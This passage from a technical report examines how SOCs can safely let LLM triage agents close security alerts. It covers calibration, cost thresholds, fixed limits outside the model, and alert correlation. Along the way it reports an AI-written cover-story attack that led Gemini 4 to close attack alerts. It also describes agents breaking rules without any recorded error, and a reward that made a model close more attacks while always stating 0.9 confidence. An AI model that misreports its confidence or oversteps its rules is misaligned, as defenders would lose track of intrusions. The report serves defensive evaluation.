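A SOC can also run the same investigation several times and count how often the verdicts agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which 53 people asked models each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller version reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. Consistency was weakly related to accuracy, and the relationship was weakest for the most consistent model.

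In the triage tests by Tsegai and colleagues, taking the majority verdict from three GPT-4.1 investigations did not help either, and missed slightly more attack alerts than a single investigation.

Disagreement between approaches was more useful. All five standard approaches dismissed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts and 879 of the 1,022 harmless ones. If a SOC had closed an alert only when all five judged it harmless, it would have missed 11.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best single approach. It would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts (14%) and run five investigations of every alert. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to escalate, but agreement isn't a good reason to close, because the SOC would still have closed 26 attack alerts.

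A SOC may offset some of these weaknesses by combining several signals. In Ding's comparison on 50 science questions, calibration error was 0.30 for agreement alone, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.13 for a combination of rankings. The sample is too small to show that the combination would work elsewhere.

### Training a separate score

A more promising approach is to estimate confidence from past results. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes a separate model that uses the whole record of an agent's work, including its initial uncertainty and how its confidence changed, to estimate the chance that the agent succeeded. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead describes training the agent itself. After each task, a scoring rule compared the agent's stated confidence at each step with whether the task succeeded. In a text-based household game, this reduced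 the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12.

The trained agent had mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A triage agent trained this way might learn that file-server alerts are difficult, but not which of them it has wrongly closed.

A simpler correction is to fit a curve that converts each raw score into the frequency observed in past cases, as Chowdhury and Tanvir did. A SOC can do this with any of the four kinds of score if it has enough alerts with reliable outcomes. If it uses old closures as proof that alerts were harmless, the curve will count every attack the SOC missed as a correct closure. Canale recommends calculating confidence outside the model's written answer, for example from the probability of the verdict, and calibrating it on alerts kept out of training. The simulation did not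 test this.

### When the base rate changes

A score calibrated in one place can be wrong in another because the base rate differs. The correction is easiest in odds. If alerts with a given score had attack odds of 1 to 9 in the calibration data, the SOC multiplies those odds by its own base-rate odds and divides by the base-rate odds in the calibration data.

Suppose a maker calibrates its score on a test set in which half the alerts come from attacks. A score of 0.90 confidence that an alert is benign then means the odds of an attack are 1 to 9. In a SOC where 1 alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, the odds for the same alert are about 1 to 90,000, and closing it is well within the cost rule. A threshold of 0.90 can therefore be much too loose or stricter than necessary, and a buyer can't tell which without knowing the base rate in the maker's calibration data.

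The base rate can also rise. Suppose a SOC calibrates its score in a quiet year, when 1 alert in 10,000 is an attack, and a criminal group then starts to target the company. If the base rate goes up to 1 in 1,000, an alert that was just at the 1 in 10,000 limit now has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack. Its score stays the same, so nothing in the product shows that the threshold is now ten times too loose.

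This correction assumes that only the number of attacks has changed, so it fails if the attacks themselves look different. Canale trained a conventional malware classifier on three months of real files and tested it on the next eleven. It still ranked files almost perfectly, with an AUROC that never fell below 0.9986, so a SOC that tracked only AUROC would have seen no problem. But the threshold that should have flagged 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total. The classifier detected 70% to 96% of those files, compared with 97% to 99% for familiar families.

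Language models' confidence scores are also less reliable on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a score that averages the stated confidence of the runs that gave the majority answer. Its calibration error was about 0.18 on questions like those used in training and 0.31 on other kinds. Special training reduced these errors to 0.10 and 0.18, but the error on unfamiliar questions was still nearly twice as large.

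### A reward that favoured closing

Training can also make confidence scores useless for deciding which alerts to close. Canale first trained the small Qwen3-4B model on correct answers that all had a confidence of 0.9. The resulting models gave 0.9 on every alert, whether their verdict was right or wrong. A closure threshold of 0.9 would close every alert they judged benign, and any higher threshold would close none. A buyer can check for this in minutes by listing an agent's scores on a few hundred alerts.

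Canale then used reinforcement learning, with the points below for each verdict. Further points for citing the right evidence are left out.

| Verdict | Points if the alert is an attack | Points if it is harmless | Average points if the chance of an attack is p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | 1 | 1 − 2p |
| Needs review | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5p |
| Malicious | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5p − 0.5 |

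A model that maximized its score would close an alert when p, the chance of an attack, was below 0.4, call it malicious when p was above 0.5, and ask for review only in between. Its cut-off for closing would be 4,000 times the limit in the $200,000 example.

In all six runs that left out some attack types, this training made the model close more attack alerts of both the omitted and the familiar types. For familiar types, the share closed rose from 11% to between 14% and 34%. However, in one run that included every attack type, the training reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. Canale could not confirm that the reward caused the increase, partly because when a model always gives 0.9, there is no way to tell how likely the model rated an attack.

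A larger penalty for closing attacks may not make the agent cautious enough. If the penalty is k points, closing an alert scores higher on average than sending it for review whenever p, the probability of an attack, is below 1 ÷ (1.5 + k). Canale's fivefold penalty lowered that limit from 0.4 to about 0.15, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take a penalty of nearly 10,000 points. Even that might have little effect with this training method, which samples eight answers to each alert and rescales their points relative to one another. If one answer closes an attack alert and the other seven send it for review, the closure gets the same rescaled score whether the penalty is 1 point or 5. Buyers should ask makers how training scored a missed attack and a needless review, and then test the agent on attack types it has not seen.

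### Formal rules for abstaining

Statisticians have studied classifiers that can abstain, or decline to answer. A triage agent abstains by escalating. Chow's rule gives the best policy for abstaining when the probabilities are correct. If every error costs the same and abstaining costs a fraction d of an error, the classifier should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − d. With a $20 review and a $200,000 error, d is 0.0001 and the required probability is 0.9999, as under the cost rule.

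Conformal risk control works with any score that ranks alerts, even if the scores are not correct probabilities. It uses labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps the average error on future alerts below a chosen level. For example, a SOC that wants a miss rate of at most 5% collects n attack alerts and counts how many of them, k, a proposed threshold would close. The threshold is acceptable if (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is at most 0.05. Adding 1 to both counts allows for the next attack alert also being missed. With 100 attack alerts, the threshold may close up to four. With 19 it must close none, and with fewer than 19 the SOC has too little evidence to close any alerts.

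This is a practical way to limit the miss rate, because a SOC can produce 100 attack alerts by running test attacks. It is much harder to use for the cost rule, because to keep wrong closures below 1 in 10,000 alerts, the SOC would need at least 9,999 labelled alerts without a single wrong closure. Even then, it would have controlled only the average risk.

The method also assumes that the labelled and future alerts are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have arrived in any order. A new kind of attack breaks this assumption. Suppose the chosen threshold closes 4% of familiar attack alerts but 40% of new ones. If a fifth of next year's attack alerts come from new kinds of attack, the miss rate will be 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 40%, or 11.2%, more than twice the guaranteed maximum of 5%. Testing on the labelled alerts cannot reveal this problem because they contain none of the new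 attacks. Intruders who learn which attack alerts the agent tends to close will also use those kinds of attack more often.

Many alerts from the same attack cause a similar problem. The formula would treat the 220 website-scanning alerts in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues as separate pieces of evidence, though they reveal very little about how the agent handles stolen passwords. A SOC should count attacks, or at least attack methods, when it decides whether n is large enough.

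### One threshold or several

A single threshold doesn't suit all alerts, because some missed attacks would cost more than others. The table applies the cost rule to four kinds of alert, using a review cost of $20 and invented losses.

| Alert | Expected loss if wrongly closed | Highest acceptable chance of an attack | Benign confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising software on an isolated test laptop | $500 | 1 in 25 | 0.96 |
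| Ordinary employee's sign-in from a new country | $20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Remote administration tool on a file server | $200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 |
| New administrator account on the company's sign-in system | $2 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99999 |

A global threshold of 0.9999 would send analysts many test-laptop alerts that cost less to close than to review. It would also let the agent close alerts about new administrator accounts at up to ten times the acceptable risk for those alerts. Separate thresholds for different kinds of alert, which Panther's product allows, avoid both mistakes. They also let the SOC correct for confidence scores that are less accurate for some alerts than others. In the earlier example, a confidence of 0.95 was right overall but badly wrong for new administrator accounts.

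A SOC with 200 detection rules and 30 confirmed attacks a year has no confirmed attacks for most of its rules, so it lacks the data to calibrate a threshold for each one. It is better to sort the rules into three or four groups by likely loss, set one threshold per group, and add test attacks to each. Elastic advises customers to turn on automatic closure one rule at a time, which lets the SOC assign each rule to a group before the agent can close any of its alerts.

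For the test laptop, a limit of 1 in 25 is loose enough to check, because finding no attacks in 75 reviewed alerts from near the threshold would support it. No SOC could collect enough examples to show that a score of 0.99999 is correct for new administrator accounts, so an analyst should review those alerts whatever confidence the agent gives.

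## Deciding which alerts may be closed without a person

Few alerts are as clear-cut as one about a new administrator account, which always needs an analyst. A SOC can sort the rest by asking four questions:

1. How much harm would a missed attack do?
2. If the agent closed the alert wrongly, would a later alert reveal the attack in time?
3. Can anyone confirm a harmless cause from a record that an intruder could not have written?
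4. How many labelled examples exist, and how many of them are attacks?

The cost rule calculates expected loss from the harm a missed attack would do and the chance of detecting it later. An investigation can meet the closure checklist only if someone can confirm a harmless cause. Without labelled attacks, nobody can measure how many the agent misses.

An alert type is narrower than a detection rule. One rule may raise alerts about new phones for both receptionists and administrators, and those alerts need separate decisions because the harm from a missed intrusion differs.

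### Four types worked through

| Alert type | Harm if missed | Would later alerts reveal it? | Can anyone confirm a harmless cause? | Labelled examples | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate of an open alert | Almost none | The first alert is still open | Yes, by comparing the two records | Thousands, though the rule needs few | A fixed rule attaches it to the first alert |
| Email that an employee reported as phishing | Moderate: usually one password or one computer | Often, through an odd sign-in or reports from colleagues | Often, if it matches a known newsletter or the company's own phishing exercise | Many, including real attacks | The agent may close it after passing tests, unless someone clicked or replied |
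| New login device for an administrator | Severe | Unreliably | Yes, but only from outside the account | Hardly any attacks | An analyst decides |
| Disabled log source | Severe | Poorly, since those alerts may need the missing log | Sometimes, through an approved change | Hardly any attacks | An analyst decides |

Software can handle the duplicate without a language model. It can compare the rule, machine, account and process, and attach the new alert to the first if they match and both alerts arrived within, say, an hour. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026), a small laboratory study, supports fixed processing for alert categories that predefined rules already cover. Sending those cases to a local language model added a substantial delay and did not improve the study's automatic validity scores. The first alert must still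 be open, because if someone closed it by mistake, software that closes every repeat on the same grounds will repeat the mistake.

VentureBeat recommends starting automation where failure is recoverable, and gives phishing triage as an example because a secondary review can catch missed escalations. That only works if the SOC does the review. If an agent closes a reported email and nobody samples its closures, the SOC depends on a later alert, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar address, to reveal a mistake. The agent also should not be allowed to close the alert once the logs show that someone opened the link or replied, because an intruder may by then have a password, and examining the email cannot rule that out.

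An analyst can usually confirm whether an administrator registered a new device by calling the administrator on a number from the staff directory. Later alerts are unlikely to reveal an intrusion missed at this point, because an intruder with a registered device can do the same things that administrators do every day.

A disabled log source also weakens later decisions, because every search of that log comes back empty from then on. A maintenance ticket might explain the gap, and the agent can find and attach it. The analyst should then check that the ticket's approval came from someone other than the user who switched off the log.

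A large number of labelled examples can give a SOC false confidence. Wei and colleagues point out that statistical models trained on analysts' past decisions can fail on new patterns and need large histories that someone keeps up to date. If only two of a SOC's 50,000 labelled sign-in alerts came from attacks, the SOC has almost no evidence about its agent's miss rate, even though it has plenty about harmless sign-ins.

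A bad answer to one question still counts against closing an alert without a person, even if the other answers are good. For example, nine out of ten alerts about disabled logging may have a clear maintenance ticket, but closing the tenth could leave the SOC unable to see the rest of an intrusion.

### Fixed limits outside the model

Even within a type that the agent may close, some alerts should go to an analyst. Ordinary software can pick these out before the model reads anything.

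- **Rare severe signals.** In Canale's pipeline, a signal that scores at least 0.9 out of 1, from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day, goes straight to analysts. The condition on frequency keeps the volume down, though a SOC with 40 such rules could still get nearly 200 of these alerts a day.
- **High accumulated risk.** Canale's software keeps a risk score for each person, device and service, which rises as weak signals about them build up. An alert with a risk of 0.9 or more goes to analysts.
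- **Critical assets.** The SOC lists the accounts and systems it can least afford to lose, such as the sign-in system and the backups. A machine that is missing from the inventory should count as critical until someone identifies it.
- **Missing data.** As under the closure checklist, the alert stays open if a log it needs is late or unreachable. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an article promoting the vendor Exaforce, advises buyers to ask whether missing data makes a system pause an action or proceed anyway.

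Canale's tests cover severe signals and accumulated risk. The pipeline had no separate limits for critical assets or missing data, so the case for those limits is based on the cost rule and the closure checklist.

A SOC could write the same limits into the model's instructions, but the model might not follow them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes agents that break a rule and tools that then make the forbidden change without recording an error. A closure that broke a limit would look like any other closure. The paper proposes running fixed checks before each change. On an airline customer service benchmark, four checks raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. Nearly all of the gain came from one check, which tested whether a booking qualified for cancellation, and the evidence for stronger models was only suggestive.

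Attackers can also influence some of the text a model reads. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the rules in a separate program, where no text given to the model can change them. If that program fails, it should block the action, which for a triage agent means leaving the alert open. The paper also reports that strict rules can stop an agent from doing useful work.

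These limits hold only if the agent has no other way to close an alert. The agent should return a verdict, and only the program that checks the limits should have permission to change an alert's status.

### Canale's complete pipeline

Canale tested this arrangement end to end in the simulated company. Unlike the earlier tests, this one used tuned detection rules and combined signals across linked people, devices and services. The fixed limits send the most serious alerts to analysts. Gemini 4 judges the rest and can close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

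The main test covered three simulated two-day periods with 209 attacks, of which the pipeline detected 127. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. It also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In one of these periods, Gemini 4 had lost 12 of 39 detected attacks when used without such limits. The complete pipeline detected 49 attacks in that period and lost none, with the same 3.3 false alarms a day.

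Better detection and combination of signals accounted for most of that improvement. To separate the effect of the limits, Canale let Gemini 4 judge every combined alert from the same detection stage and close any it called benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. This missed four attacks over the three periods. Requiring a confidence of 0.9 and a risk below 0.9 caught those four but added 2.5 false alarms a day, or about three extra reviews for each additional attack caught. Real attacks are much rarer than those in the simulation. If they were 1,000 times rarer and nothing else changed, each additional attack caught would take about 2,800 extra reviews. At $20 per review, that would cost $56,000, still well below the $200,000 loss in the earlier example.

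Applying the risk limit before the model runs, instead of afterwards, changed no decisions, but it cut model calls by 19% and removed the wait for the model's answer on the riskiest alerts.

Gemini 4 closed 109 of the 395 alerts that showed it attack events, or 28%. It lost none of the 25 attacks only because each had at least one alert that stayed open, so the result does not show that it had become good at recognising attacks. With only 25 attacks, the true loss rate could also be as high as about 11%.

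Canale then fixed the design and generated three new periods. Gemini 4 lost four of the 128 attacks detected in them, again with 5.8 false alarms a day. If about 25 attacks again depended on its verdict, it lost roughly one in six of those. Two of the four lost attacks were of types that Canale had left out when tuning the detection rules, although those types made up only 16 of the 128.

The limits matter even more with a weaker model. When Canale replaced Gemini 4 with the small Qwen3-4B model after one round of training, it missed 15 of the 25 attacks. Qwen3-4B's confidence was always 0.9, which met the confidence requirement. The other 102 attacks still reached analysts.

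The pipeline's largest weakness was detection. It found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types that Canale had used to tune the rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types held out from tuning. Gemini 4 changed neither figure. An attack that raises no alert never reaches the limits, so a SOC that tests the limits only on familiar attacks will overestimate its protection. On real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detection methods found red-team activity (by testers who play the intruders) only once when allowed up to 100 false alarms a day.

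### Shadow mode and promotion

A SOC can test its own sorting in shadow mode, in which the triage agent runs on live alerts while people still make every decision. If the agent does well enough on an alert type, the SOC can let it close alerts of that type.

Vendors usually judge whether a tool performs well enough by how often it agrees with analysts. UnderDefense's *The Complete AI SOC Implementation Guide* (2026) recommends starting with two or three use cases and requiring more than 90% agreement over 30 to 60 days. Swimlane's *How AI Can Deliver Clear and Defensible SOC Verdicts* is stricter and considers a type of case for automatic closure only at 98% agreement. At 90%, an analyst confirms each verdict with one click, and poorly tested types get a full human investigation. Elastic's own analysts already clear most alerts with a single click, much as in Swimlane's 90% tier.

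The table applies both gates to an agent that closes every alert. The counts are invented and cover 60 days, and the analysts are assumed to always be right.

| Alert type | Alerts compared | Attacks among them | Agreement | Passes 90%? | Passes 98%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported phishing email | 2,000 | 180 | 91% | Yes | No |
| Employee's sign-in from a new country | 3,000 | 2 | 99.93% | Yes | Yes |
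| New login device for an administrator | 10 | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |

This useless agent passes the 90% gate for all three types. It scores highest on the administrators' devices, where the SOC has no evidence about missed attacks.

A bigger comparison helps less than its size suggests. Swimlane compared its agents with about 35,000 human investigations, but if only 1 in 10,000 concerned an attack, the comparison would have included just three or four attacks.

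A separate set of gates in UnderDefense (2026) does cover missed attacks, by requiring zero critical misses over 30 days at the highest level of automation. If only one attack alert arrives in those 30 days, an agent that misses 40% of attack alerts still has a 60% chance of passing. If nobody re-examines the closed alerts, the agent will almost certainly pass, because a miss would probably go unnoticed.

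Shadow mode is still worth running because it shows how much work the agent would remove and how many alerts the fixed limits would hold back. To learn about misses too, the SOC should separately count the alerts that the agent would have closed but an analyst escalated, and have a senior analyst settle each one. The first analyst must decide before seeing the agent's verdict. The alerts should also be a random sample of each type, because analysts who can review only 340 of 4,500 daily alerts will otherwise open mostly severe ones.

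A better requirement is a maximum number of missed attacks out of a stated number tested. If an agent misses none of 59 independent attacks, the SOC can be 95% confident that its miss rate on attacks of that kind is below 5%. The foreign sign-ins include only two real attacks every 60 days, so collecting 59 would take nearly five years, and most of them have to be planted tests instead. Agreement on harmless alerts can then help the SOC decide whether letting the agent close alerts without review would save enough work to justify the risk.

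### What exclusions cost an overloaded team

Every alert that the agent may not close goes to analysts, who may already have too many. In Canale's pipeline, Gemini 4 reduced the alerts reaching analysts by only 23%, from 161.6 to 123.8 a day. Attacks were so common in the simulation used to test it that the reduction in a real SOC could be quite different.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organisations. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. As they handed more work to the models, their main worry shifted from false alarms to attacks missed through over-reliance. They were still very willing to adopt the tools, and said competitive pressure left them few alternatives. In *When Should You Trust AI For Mission-Critical Tasks in the SOC?*, Splunk advises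 against letting AI close alerts at all, but also cites a survey in which 59% of respondents said they had too many alerts.

A blanket ban on automatic closure would add far more review work for some types of alert than for others. A company with 30 administrators who each register two new devices a year gets 60 device-registration alerts annually. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes ten hours a year. At the same rate, the 50 foreign sign-ins a day in the table would take more than eight hours every day. Overload is therefore a strong reason to find a safe way to close most of the sign-in alerts, but it hardly justifies letting an agent close the administrators' alerts.

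Fixed limits on automatic closure can also expand to cover more alerts than analysts can review. Suppose a SOC can review 340 alerts a day, and its limits require review of 40 alerts for severe signals, 60 for accumulated risk, 120 for critical assets and 40 for missing data. These 260 alerts leave 80 reviews for everything the model escalates. If a manager then adds every server to the list of critical assets, and that group rises from 120 alerts to 500, the limits alone require 640 reviews. About 300 alerts a day would go unopened, even though the limits had excluded them from automatic closure.

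A SOC can foresee this by testing its proposed limits on last month's alerts before putting the limits into effect. The agent can also investigate the excluded alerts without closing them. If the agent's notes cut a review from ten minutes to four, the same ten analysts could handle 850 alerts a day instead of 340, enough for all 640. Four minutes is an optimistic assumption, and the SOC should time real reviews before relying on it.

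If there are still too many alerts, the SOC can fix its noisiest rules or shorten the list of critical assets, first removing those whose loss would do the least harm. Alerts that analysts cannot reach should stay open, with the riskiest first in the queue, so that the uninvestigated rate still reflects the shortage of analyst time.

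## Combining closed alerts so that a slow intrusion still shows

A closed alert can still help expose an attack if the SOC keeps it and correlates it with later ones, which means combining alerts about the same or linked accounts, devices and services. Correlation matters most in a staged intrusion, where the evidence arrives in pieces and each piece usually has an innocent explanation.

The invented intrusion against the accounts manager produced five alerts, each for a different event. This example assumes that each event happens innocently in 5% of weeks, independently of the others, and that one week in 10,000 contains an intrusion, which always causes all five.

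| Alerts seen so far that week | Chance of an innocent coincidence | Chance that the week contains an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 4% |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 44% |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 94% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 99.7% |

An analyst or agent that judges each of the five alerts alone uses the first row every time, where an innocent explanation is about 500 times as likely as an attack. Real figures would be less dramatic, because innocent events also cluster. For example, someone who travels is more likely to lose a phone. But the third alert should still worry an analyst far more than the first.

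### Correlating first or judging first

If an agent judges alerts first and the correlation software reads only those left open, each closure removes evidence from the correlation. Ndichu and colleagues describe this order in their survey of alert screening, where filtering and prioritisation come before correlation and affect which alerts reach it. Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may get no further review. The alternative is for the software to combine the signals before the agent judges them together.

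An agent that judges alerts before they are combined can partly make up for this by searching for related alerts. Elastic's workflow, for example, searches the previous 72 hours. When the invented intruder scans the network at hour 98, that search would reach back only to hour 26. It could include the alert about the remote administration tool on the file server, but not those about the foreign sign-in or the new phone.

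Neither order helps with the first alert, since there is nothing yet to combine it with. The SOC therefore has to treat an early closure as provisional. Closing an alert should remove it from the analysts' queue and label it, but the record should stay searchable and count in later calculations.

Products may not combine closed alerts this way. Microsoft says that Defender may merge incidents when, for example, the same user or device triggers several alerts within a set period. But according to Microsoft's documentation on merging, Defender does not merge an incident with a closed one or reopen resolved incidents. If the SOC has closed the foreign sign-in incident, Defender will not merge the new-phone incident with it. Defender also ignores alerts that Sentinel raises without creating an incident, according to Microsoft's Sentinel blog. A SOC that uses either product should check what its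 version does with closed alerts.

Canale's complete pipeline combines signals before closing alerts. When Gemini 4 wrongly closed an alert from an attack, another usually stayed open because the software had spread the attack's evidence over several accounts and machines. Canale also had a model write a cover story for each of seven attacks and revise it over four rounds. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of the seven attacks, but each of those two still had another alert that the attacker could not write to. These results support combining signals first, though no experiment changed only the order of the two steps.

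### The combining formula

Canale's software keeps a risk score, r, between 0 and 1 for each person, device and service. When a signal with weight w arrives, the software updates the score:

r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

The r on the right is the old score. Each signal raises the score by a fraction w of the gap between the old score and 1, so the score never exceeds 1. Statisticians call this a noisy-OR. If each signal had an independent chance w of coming from an attack, r would be the chance that at least one of them did. Canale found that the scores are useful for ranking alerts but are not reliable probabilities.

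Suppose three signals of weight 0.35 arrive close together. The first raises the score from 0 to 0.35, the second to 0.58 (1 − 0.65 × 0.65), and the third to 0.73. The alarm level is 0.7, so the third signal raises an alert. If the SOC had closed the first two and removed them from the calculation, the score would be only 0.35 after the third. The software also requires signals from two different rules, or one signal with a weight of at least 0.5, which stops one noisy rule from raising the alarm by firing repeatedly.

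A closed alert should keep its full weight in the score unless a record that an intruder could not have written explains it, as the closure checklist requires. If such a record explains the first alert, the other two bring the score to 0.58 and the alarm rightly stays silent. Reducing the weights according to the agent's confidence would let the agent's mistakes suppress the alarm almost as well as deleting the alerts. For example, if the agent is 90% confident that the first two alerts are harmless, their weights fall to 0.035 and the final score is 0.39.

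The weight depends on how severe a signal is and how often its rule fires. Canale recommends w = s ÷ (1 + f ÷ 10), where s is the signal's own score and f is the number of times a day the rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.7 has a weight of 0.35 if its rule fires ten times a day, and 0.06 if it fires 100 times. With this formula, the software found 62% of attacks and raised 30 false alarms a day. With a formula that reduced the weight of common rules less, it found the same share of attacks but raised 290 false alarms a day.

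The discount can also hide attacks. When Canale added 300 harmless new programs a day to the simulated company, a program's first appearance became routine, so it carried little weight. The software's detection rate for attacks that used a new malicious program fell from 70% to 5%. Adding a malware classifier's score as another signal raised it to 93%. The discount also helps an intruder whose activity resembles the company's most common alerts, so a SOC should check which attacks its discount hides.

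### How long old evidence should count

Old signals have to fade, or almost every account would eventually reach the alarm level. Canale's scores halve every six hours if no new signal arrives.

This suits fast attacks. If the three signals of weight 0.35 arrive a day apart, the score falls to a sixteenth of its value between signals. The second signal brings it to 0.36, and further daily signals never raise it past 0.37. Three such signals reach 0.7 only if they arrive no more than about 26 minutes apart.

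The table shows the formula applied to the invented intrusion, assuming that each alert has a weight of 0.35 and that the software has linked all five to the same score.

| Alert | Hours after the sign-in | Six-hour half-life | 24-hour half-life | One-week half-life | One-week half-life, first two alerts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign sign-in | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Removed |
| New phone | 6 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 | Removed |
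| Remote administration tool | 50 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Network scan | 98 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Transfer of 60 gigabytes | 170 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The alarm goes off only with the one-week half-life, when the scan raises the score to 0.702. This is three days before the SOC would otherwise learn of the theft, but slightly lower weights would have prevented the alarm. Without the first two alerts, the alarm would not go off even with this half-life.

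A longer memory produces many more false alarms. In Canale's tests, lengthening the half-life from 1 hour to 24 raised false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day. The share of attacks found within a budget of ten false alarms a day fell from 56% to 33%, because harmless signals piled up faster than evidence of attacks. If an employee's normal work sets off one harmless signal of weight 0.2 each day, from varying rules, her score after each signal settles at 0.21 with a six-hour half-life. With a one-week half-life it reaches 0.73, which would cross the alarm level every day.

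Canale therefore recommends a separate detector for slow attacks, but did not test one. A SOC could start with a second score that has a one-week half-life and counts only signals from rare rules or about critical assets. Reviewing the five highest scores each morning would take analysts less than an hour at ten minutes each, however much noise the score accumulated. The SOC should first run the score on old alerts with a slow attack planted among them, to see whether the attack would make the top five.

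Other settings can also lose old evidence. The model in Canale's tests received only the last 25 events behind an alert, so the earliest steps of a long intrusion were dropped first. A SOC could reserve some of those places for the earliest event from each rule. After the software raises a combined alert about a person or device, it raises no other for six hours. If the agent wrongly closes that alert, the intruder may have six hours without another combined alert, so the quiet period should end when the agent closes the alert.

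### Linking accounts, devices and services

The formula cannot help if each piece of evidence goes into a different score. In the invented intrusion, only the first two alerts name the manager.

Canale's software first uses company records to connect identities, so that a signal about a laptop also counts towards its owner. It then builds a graph linking the people, devices, services and data that appear together in events. A signal about one of these also counts, at 40% of its weight, towards those directly linked to it. If the manager's account has logged in to the file server, a signal of weight 0.35 about the server counts towards her score as a signal of weight 0.14.

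To measure the graph's contribution, Canale kept the attacks and signals the same and switched off only this sharing between neighbours. Of 121 simulated attacks that left traces in several layers of the company's systems, the software found 62% without sharing and 81% with it, with the same limit of ten false alarms a day. For 238 attacks confined to one layer, detection rose only from 63% to 66%. Sharing therefore helps most with intrusions that move from a stolen account to servers and data.

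Without the fixed budget, sharing risk between neighbours raised false alarms from 11 to 19 a day. Sharing also creates duplicate work, because one attack raises alerts about every account and machine it touches. The complete pipeline opened 4.3 case files for each attack it detected, compared with 2.2 for software that did not share risk. A SOC would need to merge these files, which Canale did not attempt.

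Links also need limits and good records. A mail server that everyone uses would link the whole company, so anything with more than 150 neighbours does not pass risk on. When Canale withheld the inventory that matches devices to owners, false alarms rose by 64%, because a person and her laptop were counted as two entities and both raised alerts.

All these results come from a simulation with complete logs. The real sign-in records from Los Alamos lacked much of what correlation needs, and Canale's methods found red-team activity in them only once within the limit on false alarms. The records covered 58 days and 1.05 billion sign-in events, but they had no tables linking people to devices and came from a single source, so no other kind of log could confirm a signal. Red-team sign-ins looked like the millions of times a real user first connected to a machine. Signals for such new connections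 fired 32,000 times a day. If one rule produced them all, the discount would reduce a score of 0.7 to a weight of about 0.0002, and it would take about 5,500 signals to reach the alarm level.

In detailed records from a single server, collected for a US defence research programme, the graph detected all three labelled attacks, each 140 seconds after it began. But it raised 109 false alarms a day, and no method detected any of the attacks when limited to ten false alarms a day. A SOC that collects little besides sign-in logs should therefore not count on correlation to recover alerts that its agent has wrongly closed, and has more reason to keep those alerts open in the first place.

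### Earlier ways of combining alerts

Risk-based alerting is the simplest established method. It adds up the scores of all signals about a person or device and raises an alert when the total passes a limit. Canale's version found 61% of attacks but raised 399 false alarms a day. When restricted to ten a day, it found only 2% of attacks. A SOC that adjusted its scores over several months would probably do better.

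*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) links the steps of an attack by following data through computers. The system records which program read which file or opened which network connection, and looks for known steps such as breaking in, gaining administrator rights and sending data out. For example, it treats the launch of a command shell as an intruder gaining a foothold only if the program responsible is closely connected to one that already showed signs of a break-in.

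HOLMES can connect steps weeks apart because it follows chains of events, however far apart the alerts arrive. In one test it reduced about three million events from five days to 86 suspicious steps. Milajerdi and colleagues report that it clearly separated attacks from harmless activity in nine recorded attack scenarios and a two-week live exercise. It also reads the computers' own records, so closing an alert removes none of the data it uses. But it needs detailed records from every machine involved, and a phone registered with a cloud sign-in service would leave no trace in them.

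NoDoze, which Hassan, Guo and colleagues presented in 2019, uses similar records to triage alerts. It combines each alert with its provenance, the chain of events that led to it. DeepCASE combines a security event with the events that came before it on the same machine, and groups similar sequences so that an analyst can judge them together. Grouping saves a lot of work, but an analyst who makes one wrong judgement can dismiss a whole group.

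Ndichu and colleagues place DeepCASE in their strongest category of evidence, which covers peer-reviewed methods tested with working analysts. But the main correlation studies they compare rely overwhelmingly on public benchmarks or simulations. There is good reason to believe that combining alerts reveals attacks that single alerts do not, but there is much less evidence of how well any particular method works in an ordinary SOC.

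### When to bring closed alerts back

Even good correlation software will sometimes leave an early alert closed. A SOC therefore needs written rules for which later events should reopen closed alerts and how far to search. The table gives a suggested starting point.

| Later event | Closed alerts to bring back | How far back |
|---|---|---|
| A combined score reaches the alarm level | All those that contributed to the score | Four half-lives, when a signal has lost about 94% of its effect |
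| The agent or an analyst escalates a new alert | All those about the same or directly linked accounts, devices and addresses | 90 days |
| An analyst confirms an attack | All those about anything the intruder used or reached | All stored records, ideally at least a year |
| An innocent explanation proves false | The alert it explained, and any later alert closed for the same reason | To the first use of the explanation |
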